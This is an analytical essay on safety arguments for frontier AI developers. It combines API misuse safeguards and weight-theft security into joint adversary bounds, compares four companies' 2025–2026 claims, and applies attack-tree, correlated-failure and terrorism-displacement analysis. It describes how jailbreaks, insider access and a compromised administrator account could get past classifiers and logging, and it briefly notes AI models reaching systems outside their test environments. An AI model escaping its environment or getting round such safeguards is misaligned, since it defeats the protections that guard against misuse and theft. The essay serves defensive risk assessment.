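The developer in Clymer and colleagues' paper is hypothetical, but Anthropic made both claims about a real model when it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 in May 2025. Its deployment standard was aimed at misuse by people with basic technical training. Its security standard covered criminal and terrorist groups, but not employees who can get access to the weights or states that target the company.

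Each standard covers some adversaries that the other leaves out:

| Adversary | Within the deployment standard's focus? | Within the security standard's scope? |
|---|---|---|
| Science graduate with no contacts at Anthropic | yes | yes |
| Terrorist group with experienced weapons scientists | no | yes |
| Employee with a basic science degree who can request the weights | yes | no |
| State programme that targets Anthropic | no | no |

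Only the first row belongs in the joint bound under the intersection rule. Anthropic could claim to withstand people with basic technical training who have no access to the weights and no powerful state behind them. That claim is valuable if true, but narrower than either standard suggests when read alone. Someone who saw terrorist organisations on the security list might assume that the classifiers also had to stop a terrorist group's virologists.

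The malicious employee in the third row is harder to dismiss. They would face the same classifiers as everyone else if they asked Claude for help through an ordinary account, but none if they copied the weights. They might also be able to ask an internal version of the model that lacked classifiers, without stealing anything. Neither standard clearly covers this third option, and the red-teaming that Anthropic required for ASL-3 covered only "generally accessible systems".

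#### Does the model help them anyway?

Anthropic left out the strongest attackers because it expected the model to add little to their abilities. This is a legitimate reason. A safety argument can deal with an adversary in two ways, by keeping them out on every route or by showing that the model gives them no significant help. If N is the set of classes that get no significant help, every class has to be in

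(W₁ ∩ W₂ ∩ … ∩ Wₙ) or N

where W₁, W₂ and so on are the sets withstood on each route. In May 2025, Anthropic's argument put targeted state attacks in N and the science graduate in the intersection.

The employee with a basic science degree is in neither the intersection nor N. They are outside the intersection because Anthropic did not claim to stop them from taking the weights. They are outside N because the capability threshold for ASL-3 describes a model that can significantly help people with this background. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 met the threshold, so the model may not have helped the employee. But then it would not have helped the science graduate either, and the ASL-3 safeguards would have been unnecessary.

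Anthropic excluded these employees in a footnote and gave no reason there, although it promised to keep improving its protections. In the later dispute over insiders, its defenders argued that the group was small and well vetted. That may be true, but it affects how likely a theft is, not how much the model would help the thief, so it belongs under C3.5 with a numerical estimate.

Membership of N can also end. According to passages quoted in The Western Journal's *Anthropic*, Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had been well below the level needed to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. It said it could no longer give the same assurance about its current models. If those models do help skilled groups, a safety argument has to show that such groups are blocked on every route.

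Anthropic has strengthened safeguards on the API route by restricting a wide range of biological questions that could serve either civilian or harmful research. Some skilled users were already using this route. In one 30-day period, the company found about 35 research efforts associated with adversarial state institutions. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable potential for misuse. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. All but one of the misuse cases involved models less capable than the Fable and Mythos classes.

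Given these cases, a developer can't leave states out of the API half of its argument by assuming they have no reason to use the model. The cases don't show that any state has tried to steal the weights.

### What four companies claimed in 2025

By August 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had joined Anthropic in saying that their best models might have dangerous biological capabilities. AI Lab Watch summed up all four positions as the same joint claim. The models could substantially help extremists, though not states, and the companies said that classifiers kept extremists from misusing the API while security kept them from stealing the weights. The details behind this claim varied a great deal:

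| Company | API safeguards | Claim about weight security | AI Lab Watch's view of the security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | published plan based on classifiers, with decent evidence | highly protected against most attackers, including organised cybercrime and corporate spies, but not insiders with weight access | adequate if true, but the exclusion is dubious |
| OpenAI | published plan based on classifiers, with decent evidence | risks "sufficiently minimized"; no attackers named | probably slightly above SL2 |
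| Google DeepMind | classifiers, with almost no details | SL2 | credible but inadequate |
| xAI | "filters", with no details | sufficient against a "motivated non-state actor" | very implausible |

The table is one critic's assessment, based largely on what the companies had published. The level given for OpenAI is openly a guess, and confidential evidence could have changed any of the judgements. AI Lab Watch also thought misuse through an API was a relatively small problem and that the companies were much less prepared for theft. One of its reasons was that companies could stop offering a model widely if misuse became serious, but could not withdraw a stolen copy.

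The joint bounds are mostly narrow or unknown. Google DeepMind's bound could not include a crime syndicate, however good its classifiers were, because SL2 is meant to stop professional hackers looking for an easy target. OpenAI's bound is unknown because the company didn't say which attackers its weight security was meant to stop. Its threshold for "High" biological capability mentions novices, but as people who might benefit from the model rather than attackers who might steal it.

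xAI made the broadest security claim of the four and gave no justification for it. AI Lab Watch doubted it partly because even Google did not claim to be that secure. On the day xAI made the claim, there were also reports that it had accidentally published hundreds of thousands of users' conversations with its chatbot, Grok. A leak of conversations is a different failure from a theft of weights, but it is some evidence about how carefully a company handles data.

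The evidence about xAI's API was also mixed. The company said that even without filters its model answered almost no harmful requests, 0% normally and 1% with a jailbreak. AI Lab Watch pointed out that the model would answer direct requests about making sarin, a nerve agent, but conceded that xAI might have chosen narrow safeguards on purpose. Anthropic similarly did not design its ASL-3 safeguards to block single, commonly available facts, such as sarin's chemical formula. Instructions for making sarin are more useful to an attacker than its formula, so this comparison only partly excuses xAI.

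AI Lab Watch also questioned whether some companies' safeguards were running all the time. A later disclosure by Anthropic justified the question. From May 2025 to April 2026, the company's classifiers against biological weapons did not run on 133 million exchanges with contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The number of exchanges doesn't measure harm, or show how many contractors there were or whether any of them wanted a weapon. But the lapse is a serious problem for a claim like C3, because a large amount of use took place without a central safeguard for eleven months, without any attacker having to remove it.

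### Anthropic's joint claim in 2026

GovAI explains that Anthropic's policy before version 3.0 committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. The list of attackers in ASL-3 was therefore part of a condition Anthropic had set for itself. In February 2026, Anthropic gave several reasons for changing this approach: tests had left it unsure whether models had crossed its thresholds, governments had acted slowly, and some protections at higher levels might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Its examples of hard tasks included preventing misuse by states and reaching RAND's SL5.

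The replacement separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry. In the recommendations, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) joins the two claims in a single sentence. A developer should argue strongly that its model does not make certain people much more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether they use its "product surfaces" or steal the weights. Product surfaces are the ways in which customers use a model, such as an API or a chat application. The people in question depend on what the model can do:

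| What the model can do | Adversaries named | Weight security suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons | individual users and relatively small teams | precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones | threat actors, including well-resourced and well-staffed ones | roughly SL4 |
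| Fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams in key fields | all users and teams, including those backed by leading states, and malicious insiders | roughly SL4, with strong internal controls |

This is a clear improvement on ASL-3 because both parts of the claim cover the same adversaries. The policy also measures the result by how much more likely people are to cause harm, so a developer can meet the standard either by keeping an adversary out or by showing that the model would not help them. These are the two options in the formula above.

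The first row can be read in more than one way. If a crime syndicate steals the weights and publishes them, individuals who had no part in the theft may become more likely to cause catastrophic harm. Read literally, the claim therefore requires the developer to stop the syndicate too, and precautions against opportunistic theft would not be enough. A narrower reading requires the developer to stop only thefts by the individuals and small teams themselves, and doesn't cover copies that somebody else passes on. A developer making this claim should say which reading it means.

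The attacker in the last row is stronger than the suggested security can reliably stop. RAND designed SL4 to withstand most ordinary operations by leading state hackers, and SL5 for their top-priority operations. A model that could automate weapons or AI research would be an obvious top-priority target. The policy partly avoids this conflict by letting developers plan for the strongest plausible attackers not already bound by a credible safety regime. If every leading state had joined such a regime, SL4 might be enough against the remaining attackers. Without one, the recommended security is below the level RAND designed for such a target.

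The first two rows still leave a gap for insiders. An employee who takes the weights is an individual committing theft, so the first row may cover them, but the policy does not say so. An employee who misuses an internal tool is not using a product surface and has not stolen anything. Only the last row explicitly covers malicious insiders, including the chief executive and others with the highest level of access. It also requires the developer to consider internal tools that have fewer restrictions than its products. Until a model reaches the last row's threshold, the recommendations leave open the route that the contractors' unfiltered exchanges revealed.

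#### How much of this Anthropic promises

Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own, and its firmer promises depend on what competitors do. Some are meant to keep it in line with the recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are following them too. Another applies if Anthropic has built or will soon build a model that meets the last threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. Anthropic would then require a strong argument along the lines of the recommendations, and would delay development and deployment until it had one or no longer believed it had a significant lead.

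In other situations, Anthropic's own plans apply. For known chemical and biological weapons, it will keep its protections at least as strong as those of ASL-3, and it expects to meet the recommendation continuously. For new weapons, it will extend protections of at least that strength to more uses of the model, but it does not say that it expects to meet the recommendation. That recommendation is much more demanding, since ASL-3 did not cover attacks by states that target the company, whereas SL4 should stop most of those states' ordinary operations.

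The difference already matters for the first threshold. *CB Threat Models*, which discusses the system card for *Claude Mythos Preview*, reports that the model had probably crossed that threshold. The measures listed in response include classifiers, controls on exempted accounts, a bug bounty, and security to reduce the risk of weight theft. Anthropic called the remaining catastrophic risk "very low but not negligible". This list shows that the company considered both routes, but a reader would also need to know which attackers each measure stops to test the joint claim.

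That argument would appear in the Risk Report, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. For each threat, Anthropic must estimate the risk that remains after its protections and discuss whether it has crossed a threshold and is meeting the matching recommendation. The first report, published in February 2026, included evidence about the availability of highly effective universal jailbreaks and how the company deals with them. It also compared the company's position on known and new weapons with the recommendations.

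Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out its case about misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend, in eight numbered claims. It treats chemical and biological weapons less formally, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*. Numbered claims make gaps easier to find. For example, the gap in Clymer and colleagues' case is visible largely because they wrote C3 down and listed the evidence for it.

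#### Progress on each half

Anthropic has made more measurable progress on API safeguards. It wanted an internal method that could find jailbreaks at least as well as all its bug-bounty participants together, in case it later had to withstand more sophisticated attackers. In October 2026, it announced that it had met this goal ahead of schedule, after comparing an automated system with bounties run against its biological weapons classifiers between April and September (*Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, 2026). Anthropic judged its own success, and a system that outperforms bounty hunters may still not match a state's team. But this kind of evidence could eventually extend the API claim to stronger adversaries.

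According to its policy updates, Anthropic had launched "moonshot" research projects by April 2026 to explore unusual ways of protecting model weights from the world's best-resourced attackers. These projects are still research, so they can't yet support a claim that such attackers would fail. Even if the new red-teaming showed that a state could not jailbreak Claude, the joint bound could not include that state while it might still steal the weights.

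The published evidence about other developers supports fewer conclusions. OpenAI's 2025 weight-security claim didn't name the attackers it had in mind. Its refusal rates for GPT-6 Astra and automated red-teaming of GPT-5.6 don't name them either, because both concern the API. Google DeepMind had moved to version 3.0 of its framework by December 2025. AI Lab Watch's assessment therefore records what these companies claimed at the time, and a safety argument about a current model should start from their current documents.

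Anthropic's position may also have changed. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (November 2026), an AI-written article citing the Financial Times, reported that the company had activated part of its policy shortly before its stock market flotation. If that part is the threshold for automated research, Anthropic will have to discuss in its next Risk Report whether it meets the recommendation on malicious insiders. If it redacts the report heavily, at least one outside reviewer would have to see a fuller version. That reviewer could check how many people can copy the weights or use Claude without its classifiers.

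## Missing routes, shared failures and attackers who switch

A reviewer who sees every confidential figure behind an adversary bound can still approve a wrong bound, because the attack tree that uses those figures may itself be wrong. It may omit a route, or treat two defences as separate when one person controls both. Attackers may also respond to a new defence in ways the calculation doesn't allow for.

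### Routes nobody drew

An analyst can only take the minimum over the routes on the tree, and the true minimum may be lower:

lowest cost over all routes ≤ lowest cost over the known routes

The calculated cost is therefore a ceiling on the cost of the cheapest attack, while a safety claim needs a floor. The other calculations err in the same direction. Leaving out a route can't raise the estimated chance of a successful attack or remove an adversary class from the bound, so an incomplete tree never makes the developer look less safe than it is.

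In the worked tree, the cheapest route cost $505,000 after the developer had improved its classifiers and withdrawn fine-tuning. If an outsider could spend $20,000 to take over a contractor's account that had no classifiers, the cheapest route would actually cost $20,000. Such a gap is plausible, since Anthropic's biological classifiers did not run on its contractors' exchanges for eleven months. Missing routes also matter more as the known routes become more expensive. Before the improvements, only an overlooked route below $40,000 would have changed the answer, but afterward any overlooked route below $505,000 would.

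In 2026, AI models under test reached systems outside their test environments, so a developer has to count test environments as routes too. OpenAI has also given government testers versions of its models with no guardrails, and an intruder who got into such a test would have no classifiers to defeat.

RAND's list of 38 ways to steal weights shows how careful researchers can still leave gaps. RAND collected candidates from the literature and from its experts, and kept a method if it met one of three conditions:

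- RAND found evidence that somebody had used it against a real system.
- Most of the experts who commented on it thought it new but likely.
- Several experts testified that attackers had used it, although the evidence was not public.

These conditions keep out speculation, but they also exclude any method that nobody has used yet and most experts don't expect. The list is probably least complete for the strongest states, which can develop methods years before the public learns of them. Herley (2016) argues more generally in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* that nobody can list every possible attack, because the number keeps growing and defenders probably don't know some existing ones.

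One remedy is to use software to build or check the tree, which relies less on the analyst's imagination. *Beyond 2014* (Wideł, Audinot and colleagues, 2019), a survey of mathematical methods for attack trees, calls building large trees by hand tedious and error-prone. Some of the programs it describes generate part of a tree from a formal model of the system, and others check whether the nodes of an existing tree match real paths through the system. If the model includes every account that can read the weights, the program won't omit one. But it can't find a route through something the model leaves out, such as an unregistered backup copy.

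An analyst can also compare the tree with existing catalogues of attackers' methods, such as the widely used MITRE ATT&CK and its counterpart for AI systems, MITRE ATLAS. RAND drew on both but organised its own list differently, so the two catalogues offer a partly independent check.

Two teams working separately can estimate how many routes both have missed. Suppose one team finds 20 routes, the other finds 15, and 12 are on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 20 routes, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all routes, the total is 15 / 0.6 = 25. Together the teams found 23, so about two are missing. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking some and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The estimate will be too low if the teams had similar training and overlooked the same routes. It also doesn't measure how difficult the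 missing routes are, and a single easy one is enough to invalidate the claim.

A developer with a probability limit can set part of it aside for routes it hasn't found. To keep the yearly chance of a successful attack below 5%, it could reserve one percentage point and divide the other four among the known routes. The reserve is a guess, but a developer without one is assuming that an attack by an unknown route has no chance of success. The developer should increase the reserve whenever a tester or a real attacker gets in by a route that was not on the tree.

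### Layers that fail together

An attack under an AND node, where the attacker has to complete every step, can be easier than it looks if one failure defeats several defences. For example, if one administrator can switch off the classifiers, delete the logs and change who may copy the weights, an attacker who takes over that administrator's account gets past all three defences at once.

Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, calculates how much protection layers give if they fail independently. Let p be the chance that one layer fails against an attempt, n the number of layers and N the number of independent attempts. The chance that at least one attempt gets through every layer is

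L = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ

With ten poor layers of defence, each failing 43% of the time, the chance that at least one of five attempts gets through them all is about 0.1%. By the same formula, 17 more layers of the same quality would keep the chance that low for five million attempts. Lohn concludes that a modest number of extra defences can offset an enormous growth in attacks, which AI might bring.

That conclusion doesn't hold if the layers share a cause of failure. Suppose a thief must get past an approval system and a limit on outgoing data to steal the weights, and each fails in 10% of attempts. If the failures are independent, both fail in 1% of attempts.

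Now suppose that in 2% of attempts the thief controls an administrator's account that can disable both layers. Each layer still fails 10% of the time overall, so a separate test of either would give the same result as before. When the account is safe, each layer fails about 8.2% of the time. The chance that both fail is now

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.082² ≈ 0.027

The risk is more than two and a half times the independent figure, and the difference grows as the developer adds layers that the same account controls:

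| Layers | Independent failures | With the shared account |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 2.0% |

Adding layers cannot bring the risk below 2%, because a thief who controls the account can bypass all of them. Halving the chance that a thief controls the account would cut the risk with two layers from 2.7% to 1.7%, a larger reduction than a third layer would give.

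The analyst can correct the tree by giving the shared cause its own branch:

- Get past both layers
  - Take over the account that controls both
  - Defeat the layers separately
    - Defeat the approval system
    - Defeat the limit on outgoing data

The top node is an OR node, and only "defeat the layers separately" is an AND node. If the account also controls the classifiers, it belongs on the API branch too, and the analyst has to treat both appearances as one event.

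To find such causes, the analyst can list the accounts, software, suppliers and training data on which each defence depends, and look for any that appear more than once. A classifier and a model's refusals may share a weakness if the developer trained both on the same examples. Wideł and colleagues also cover Bayesian networks, which let an analyst specify how the failure of one step changes the chance that another fails. But these probabilities are hard to obtain, since a developer may never have seen two of its defences fail together. Removing the shared cause is often easier, for example by having different people administer the classifiers and the weight storage.

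Dependence between attack attempts helps the defender, unlike dependence between layers of defense. Lohn points out that today's worms and botnets (networks of hijacked computers) mostly repeat one attack, so a target that withstands the first copy usually withstands them all. If an attack has a 1% chance of working, a thousand identical copies still have only about a 1% chance, while a thousand independent attempts with the same odds would almost certainly succeed at least once. AI agents that vary their attacks could therefore increase the danger even if no single attack improved.

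Lohn also considers attackers who learn. In this version, a layer that an attacker has broken once stays broken for that attacker, who can concentrate on the next one. The average number of attempts needed is roughly

n × (1 − p) / p

If 15 layers each have a 5% chance of failing, an attacker who can defeat them one at a time, keeping the progress made on each, needs 285 attempts. An attacker who must defeat all 15 in a single attempt needs about 3 × 10¹⁹ attempts on average. Jailbreakers learn in much the same way as the first attacker when they keep a wording that got past one safeguard and adjust the rest.

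The developer relies on noticing such attackers in time. In Lohn's example, each attempt has a 5% chance of detection, and the defender repairs every broken layer after detecting an attacker. Even with 100,000 attackers, the chance that any of them succeeds is less than 5%. But an attacker who can switch off the logs faces no risk of detection and can keep trying until they succeed.

### What metal detectors did to terrorism

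The attack-defence models described earlier assume that when a defender closes the cheapest route, the attacker moves to the next cheapest. Terrorism researchers have tested a similar idea on real attacks. US airports began screening passengers with metal detectors on 5 January 1973, and airports elsewhere soon did the same.

In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, Enders and Sandler (1993) used quarterly data on transnational terrorism from 1968 to 1988. Their method, vector autoregression, predicts the number of each kind of attack from the recent numbers of all kinds. They combined it with a test of whether attacks rose or fell after each of six policies began. This let them look for a fall in hijackings and a rise in other attacks at the same time.

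Sandler (2003), in *Collective Action and Transnational Terrorism*, reports the changes they associated with metal detectors:

| Kind of attack | Change per quarter |
|---|---|
| Aircraft hijackings | 14 fewer |
| Other hostage-takings | almost 12 more |
| Assassinations | 7 more |

Together, these figures amount to about five more attacks per quarter. This doesn't prove that terrorism increased overall, because the table omits kinds of attack that fell, including threats and incidents involving diplomats. Other changes in early 1973 could also have affected the results. Still, anyone who counted only hijackings would have missed most of what happened. An earlier estimate that did so found a drop of almost 11 hijackings per quarter from a previous average of more than 16.

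Similarly, after the US government fortified its embassies in October 1976, attacks on US diplomatic targets fell from about eight per quarter to just over three. But more diplomats and military personnel were assassinated outside the secured compounds. Sandler considers these replacement attacks more harmful to society than those the fortifications prevented.

Later reviews leave the size of the effect uncertain. In *The Effectiveness of Counter-Terrorism Strategies*, Lum, Kennedy and Sherley (2006) found more than 20,000 studies of terrorism, but only seven contained moderately rigorous evaluations of a counter-terrorism programme. CrimeSolutions, a US Department of Justice website that rates methods of preventing crime, summarises their results for five studies of airport security. On average, hijackings fell by about six per unit of time and other attacks rose by about seven. The effect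 on total attacks was not statistically significant. Four of the five studies used data from 1968 to 1988, so they are not truly independent confirmations of Enders and Sandler's findings.

Hsu and Apel (2015), in *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion*, studied groups that had attacked aviation before airports installed metal detectors. They found both displacement to other attacks and "diffusion of benefits", a fall in attacks even where nobody had added protection. They note that research on ordinary crime also finds displacement far from inevitable. An analyst therefore shouldn't assume either that every blocked attacker will switch or that none will.

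Attackers will probably switch more often between routes that need similar skills and resources. In the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, Enders described a one-for-one switch from hijackings to other logistically complex attacks, such as kidnappings. A group that can organise a hijacking can probably organise a kidnapping. Likewise, a customer who loses fine-tuning access can try a jailbreak, a stolen API key or another company's model, but few such customers could break into a data centre.

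The worked tree shows how much this can matter. Withdrawing fine-tuning reduced the upper limit on the yearly chance of success from 0.055 to 0.025, on the assumption that blocked adversaries gave up. Let s be the share of successful fine-tuning attacks that the same people would replace with a successful attack on another route. The limit becomes

0.025 + 0.03 × s

If half of the attacks move, the limit is 0.04 and the developer gets half the benefit it expected. If all of them move, it gets no benefit.

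Switching can make a good safeguard increase harm, much as it did at the embassies. In the worked tree, stealing the weights does 50 times as much harm as an API attack, so withdrawing fine-tuning would increase expected harm if more than one in 50 of the blocked attacks led to a successful theft. A group with $40,000 couldn't afford the $750,000 insider route, but a richer group that had used fine-tuning only because it was cheap might.

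A developer can reduce this problem by recalculating every route after each change and watching the neighbouring routes once a safeguard is in place. After withdrawing fine-tuning, for example, it could check whether more people apply for exemptions from the classifiers. It should also value measures that work on all routes. Sandler favours policies that reduce terrorists' resources because such policies should reduce attacks of every kind. Similarly, removing dangerous knowledge from a model reduces what an adversary can gain from it by any route.

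A quiet period after a new defence is weak evidence that the defence works, because attackers can change their timing as well as their method. According to Sandler, terrorists sometimes respond to a retaliatory raid by bringing forward attacks they had planned for later. A lull follows while they replace what they have used up, and the news media may mistake it for a sign that the raid succeeded.

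### Why most weak links are never attacked

The opposite mistake is to assume that attackers will exploit every weakness. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, Florêncio and Herley (2013) asked why most internet users seem to escape harm each year, although many are careless about security. Their explanation is that attacks on large numbers of people have to be profitable on average. Knowing the name of somebody's dog may occasionally open a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the information is worth.

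Herley supposes there are two billion internet users and two million criminals. Each criminal would then have a thousand users to attack, so most users can't be facing someone who will keep trying until something works. Criminals who want money also need their average gain, counting failures, to exceed their costs.

Finding suitable victims can use up all the profit. If one user in 10,000 is worth attacking, a criminal who needs one success in 20 attempts must find a sign that is about 500 times as common among profitable victims as among other people. Turning access into money is also difficult. Banks reverse many fraudulent transfers, so a thief with stolen passwords needs other people to receive the money and send it on. A botnet that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently earned its owners only $2.7 million.

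Herley also objects that, under weakest-link reasoning, a defender has to block every attack, so blocking nine out of ten is worth no more than blocking none, and the defender has no basis for deciding which to block first. The intersection rule has the same problem, but a developer who calculates expected harm alongside the bound can at least account for partial improvements.

Most of this argument doesn't apply to a determined group that wants a particular model. Herley assumes many targets, fewer attackers and a need for profit. Only a few well-known companies have the most capable models, so thieves don't have to search for a victim. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* explains that an attacker who puts effort into each victim needs the victims' value to be visible and very concentrated. The weights of a leading model meet both conditions unusually well.

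A person who wants a biological weapon doesn't have to make a profit. Herley accepts the stricter rule for high-assurance settings, and in his model it also applies if the attacker's gain is unlimited or the attack costs nothing. He considers neither condition realistic for crimes committed for money, but a terrorist may value success so highly that the gain is practically unlimited.

Such attackers also need very few successes. Sandler reports that the bomb that exploded under the World Trade Center in 1993 cost $400 and caused $550 million in damage. After narrowly failing to kill Margaret Thatcher in 1984, the IRA wrote to the British government that "we have only to be lucky once".

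Buldas and colleagues defend leaving terrorism out of their profit-based model by citing a 2004 figure that only 1% of threats to information systems had terrorist motives. This figure supports using their model for ordinary companies, but less so for a dangerous AI model, where 1% of the threats could cause most of the harm.

The economic argument is still useful for other kinds of misuse. Fraudsters who use a model to write scam messages need many victims and a profit, so a safeguard that doubles their costs may stop most of them even if it leaves a jailbreak open. A developer could therefore estimate average costs and profits for fraud, and use weakest-path analysis for weapons that could kill thousands.

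Damage control is another reason not to treat every broken link as a disaster. *weakest link fallacy* uses the example of payment cards. A criminal may abuse a card, but card readers regularly receive an updated list of blocked numbers, which limits how long the abuse can continue. The essay concludes that a properly designed system doesn't fail when its weakest link does. That conclusion fits a jailbreak that the developer can detect and patch within days, but not a weight theft.

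### Probabilities that depend on the defender

Buldas and colleagues explain that calculations of expected harm work better for natural disasters and general crime than for targeted attacks, because statistics exist for events such as floods and burglaries. A targeted attack is often specific to its victim and may happen only once, and companies are reluctant to share information about their incidents.

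A more basic problem would remain even with good data, because the probability of an attack describes what attackers do under the present defences. Improving one defence can make them look for another way in. Someone who changes a single leaf value and leaves the rest alone is assuming that attackers won't respond, and may choose the new defence because of that assumption.

The profit calculation of Buldas and colleagues avoids this problem if the analyst repeats it after each new defence, but the analyst must put a price on everything the attacker wants or fears. When no sensible price exists, the analyst can report separately how often adversaries might try a route and how often those attempts would succeed.

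Suppose red-teaming and expert judgement suggest that a skilled gang would succeed in 5% of attempts to steal the weights. If there is one attempt every ten years, the yearly chance of theft is about 0.5%. With four independent attempts a year, it is about 19%. A single figure in the middle would hide that nearly all the difference comes from the attackers' interest, which the developer can't measure by testing its defences. That interest could rise quickly if the developer released a much more capable model.

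### Values that go out of date

Every leaf value describes an attack at a particular time. A published jailbreak takes almost no effort to use until the developer patches it. The adversary then has to find another one, so the value rises. It may not return to its level before publication, however, because the published jailbreak could give other people a useful starting point.

Terrorists adapted to metal detectors in a similar way. According to Sandler, they replaced metal guns with plastic ones and hand grenades with bottles of inflammable liquid, and media reports let other groups copy each innovation quickly. Only the first group had to invent the method, so an analyst who based an estimate of the attack's difficulty on the effort of inventing it would have overestimated the effort other groups needed.

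Attacks can also become cheaper gradually. If the cost of a route halves every h years, an adversary with budget B will be able to afford a route that now costs C after

t = h × log₂(C / B)

As a purely hypothetical example, if automation halved the cost of the worked tree's $505,000 jailbreak every year, a group with $200,000 could afford it after about 16 months, and a novice with $30,000 after about four years. The developer would therefore need to retest its claim to keep out the group well before 16 months, even if nobody found a flaw in the original test.

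A developer can make such changes easier to notice by recording each value's date and source, along with the events that would invalidate it. For a jailbreak estimate, these events might include a new classifier, a new form of access or a published attack. When one of them happens, the developer should recalculate the whole adversary bound, because changing one leaf can move the weakest path to another branch.

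An attack tree needs different values for states from the start, since they may already own tools such as the $500,000 browser exploit. The main cost of using such a tool again is the risk that the victim discovers it and the vendor fixes the flaw. If each use carries a 4% risk of this and a replacement costs $500,000, the expected cost per use is $20,000. If that risk rose to 40%, the expected cost would be $200,000. Detection can therefore make a state more reluctant to use the tool, even if the alarm would come too late to save the weights.
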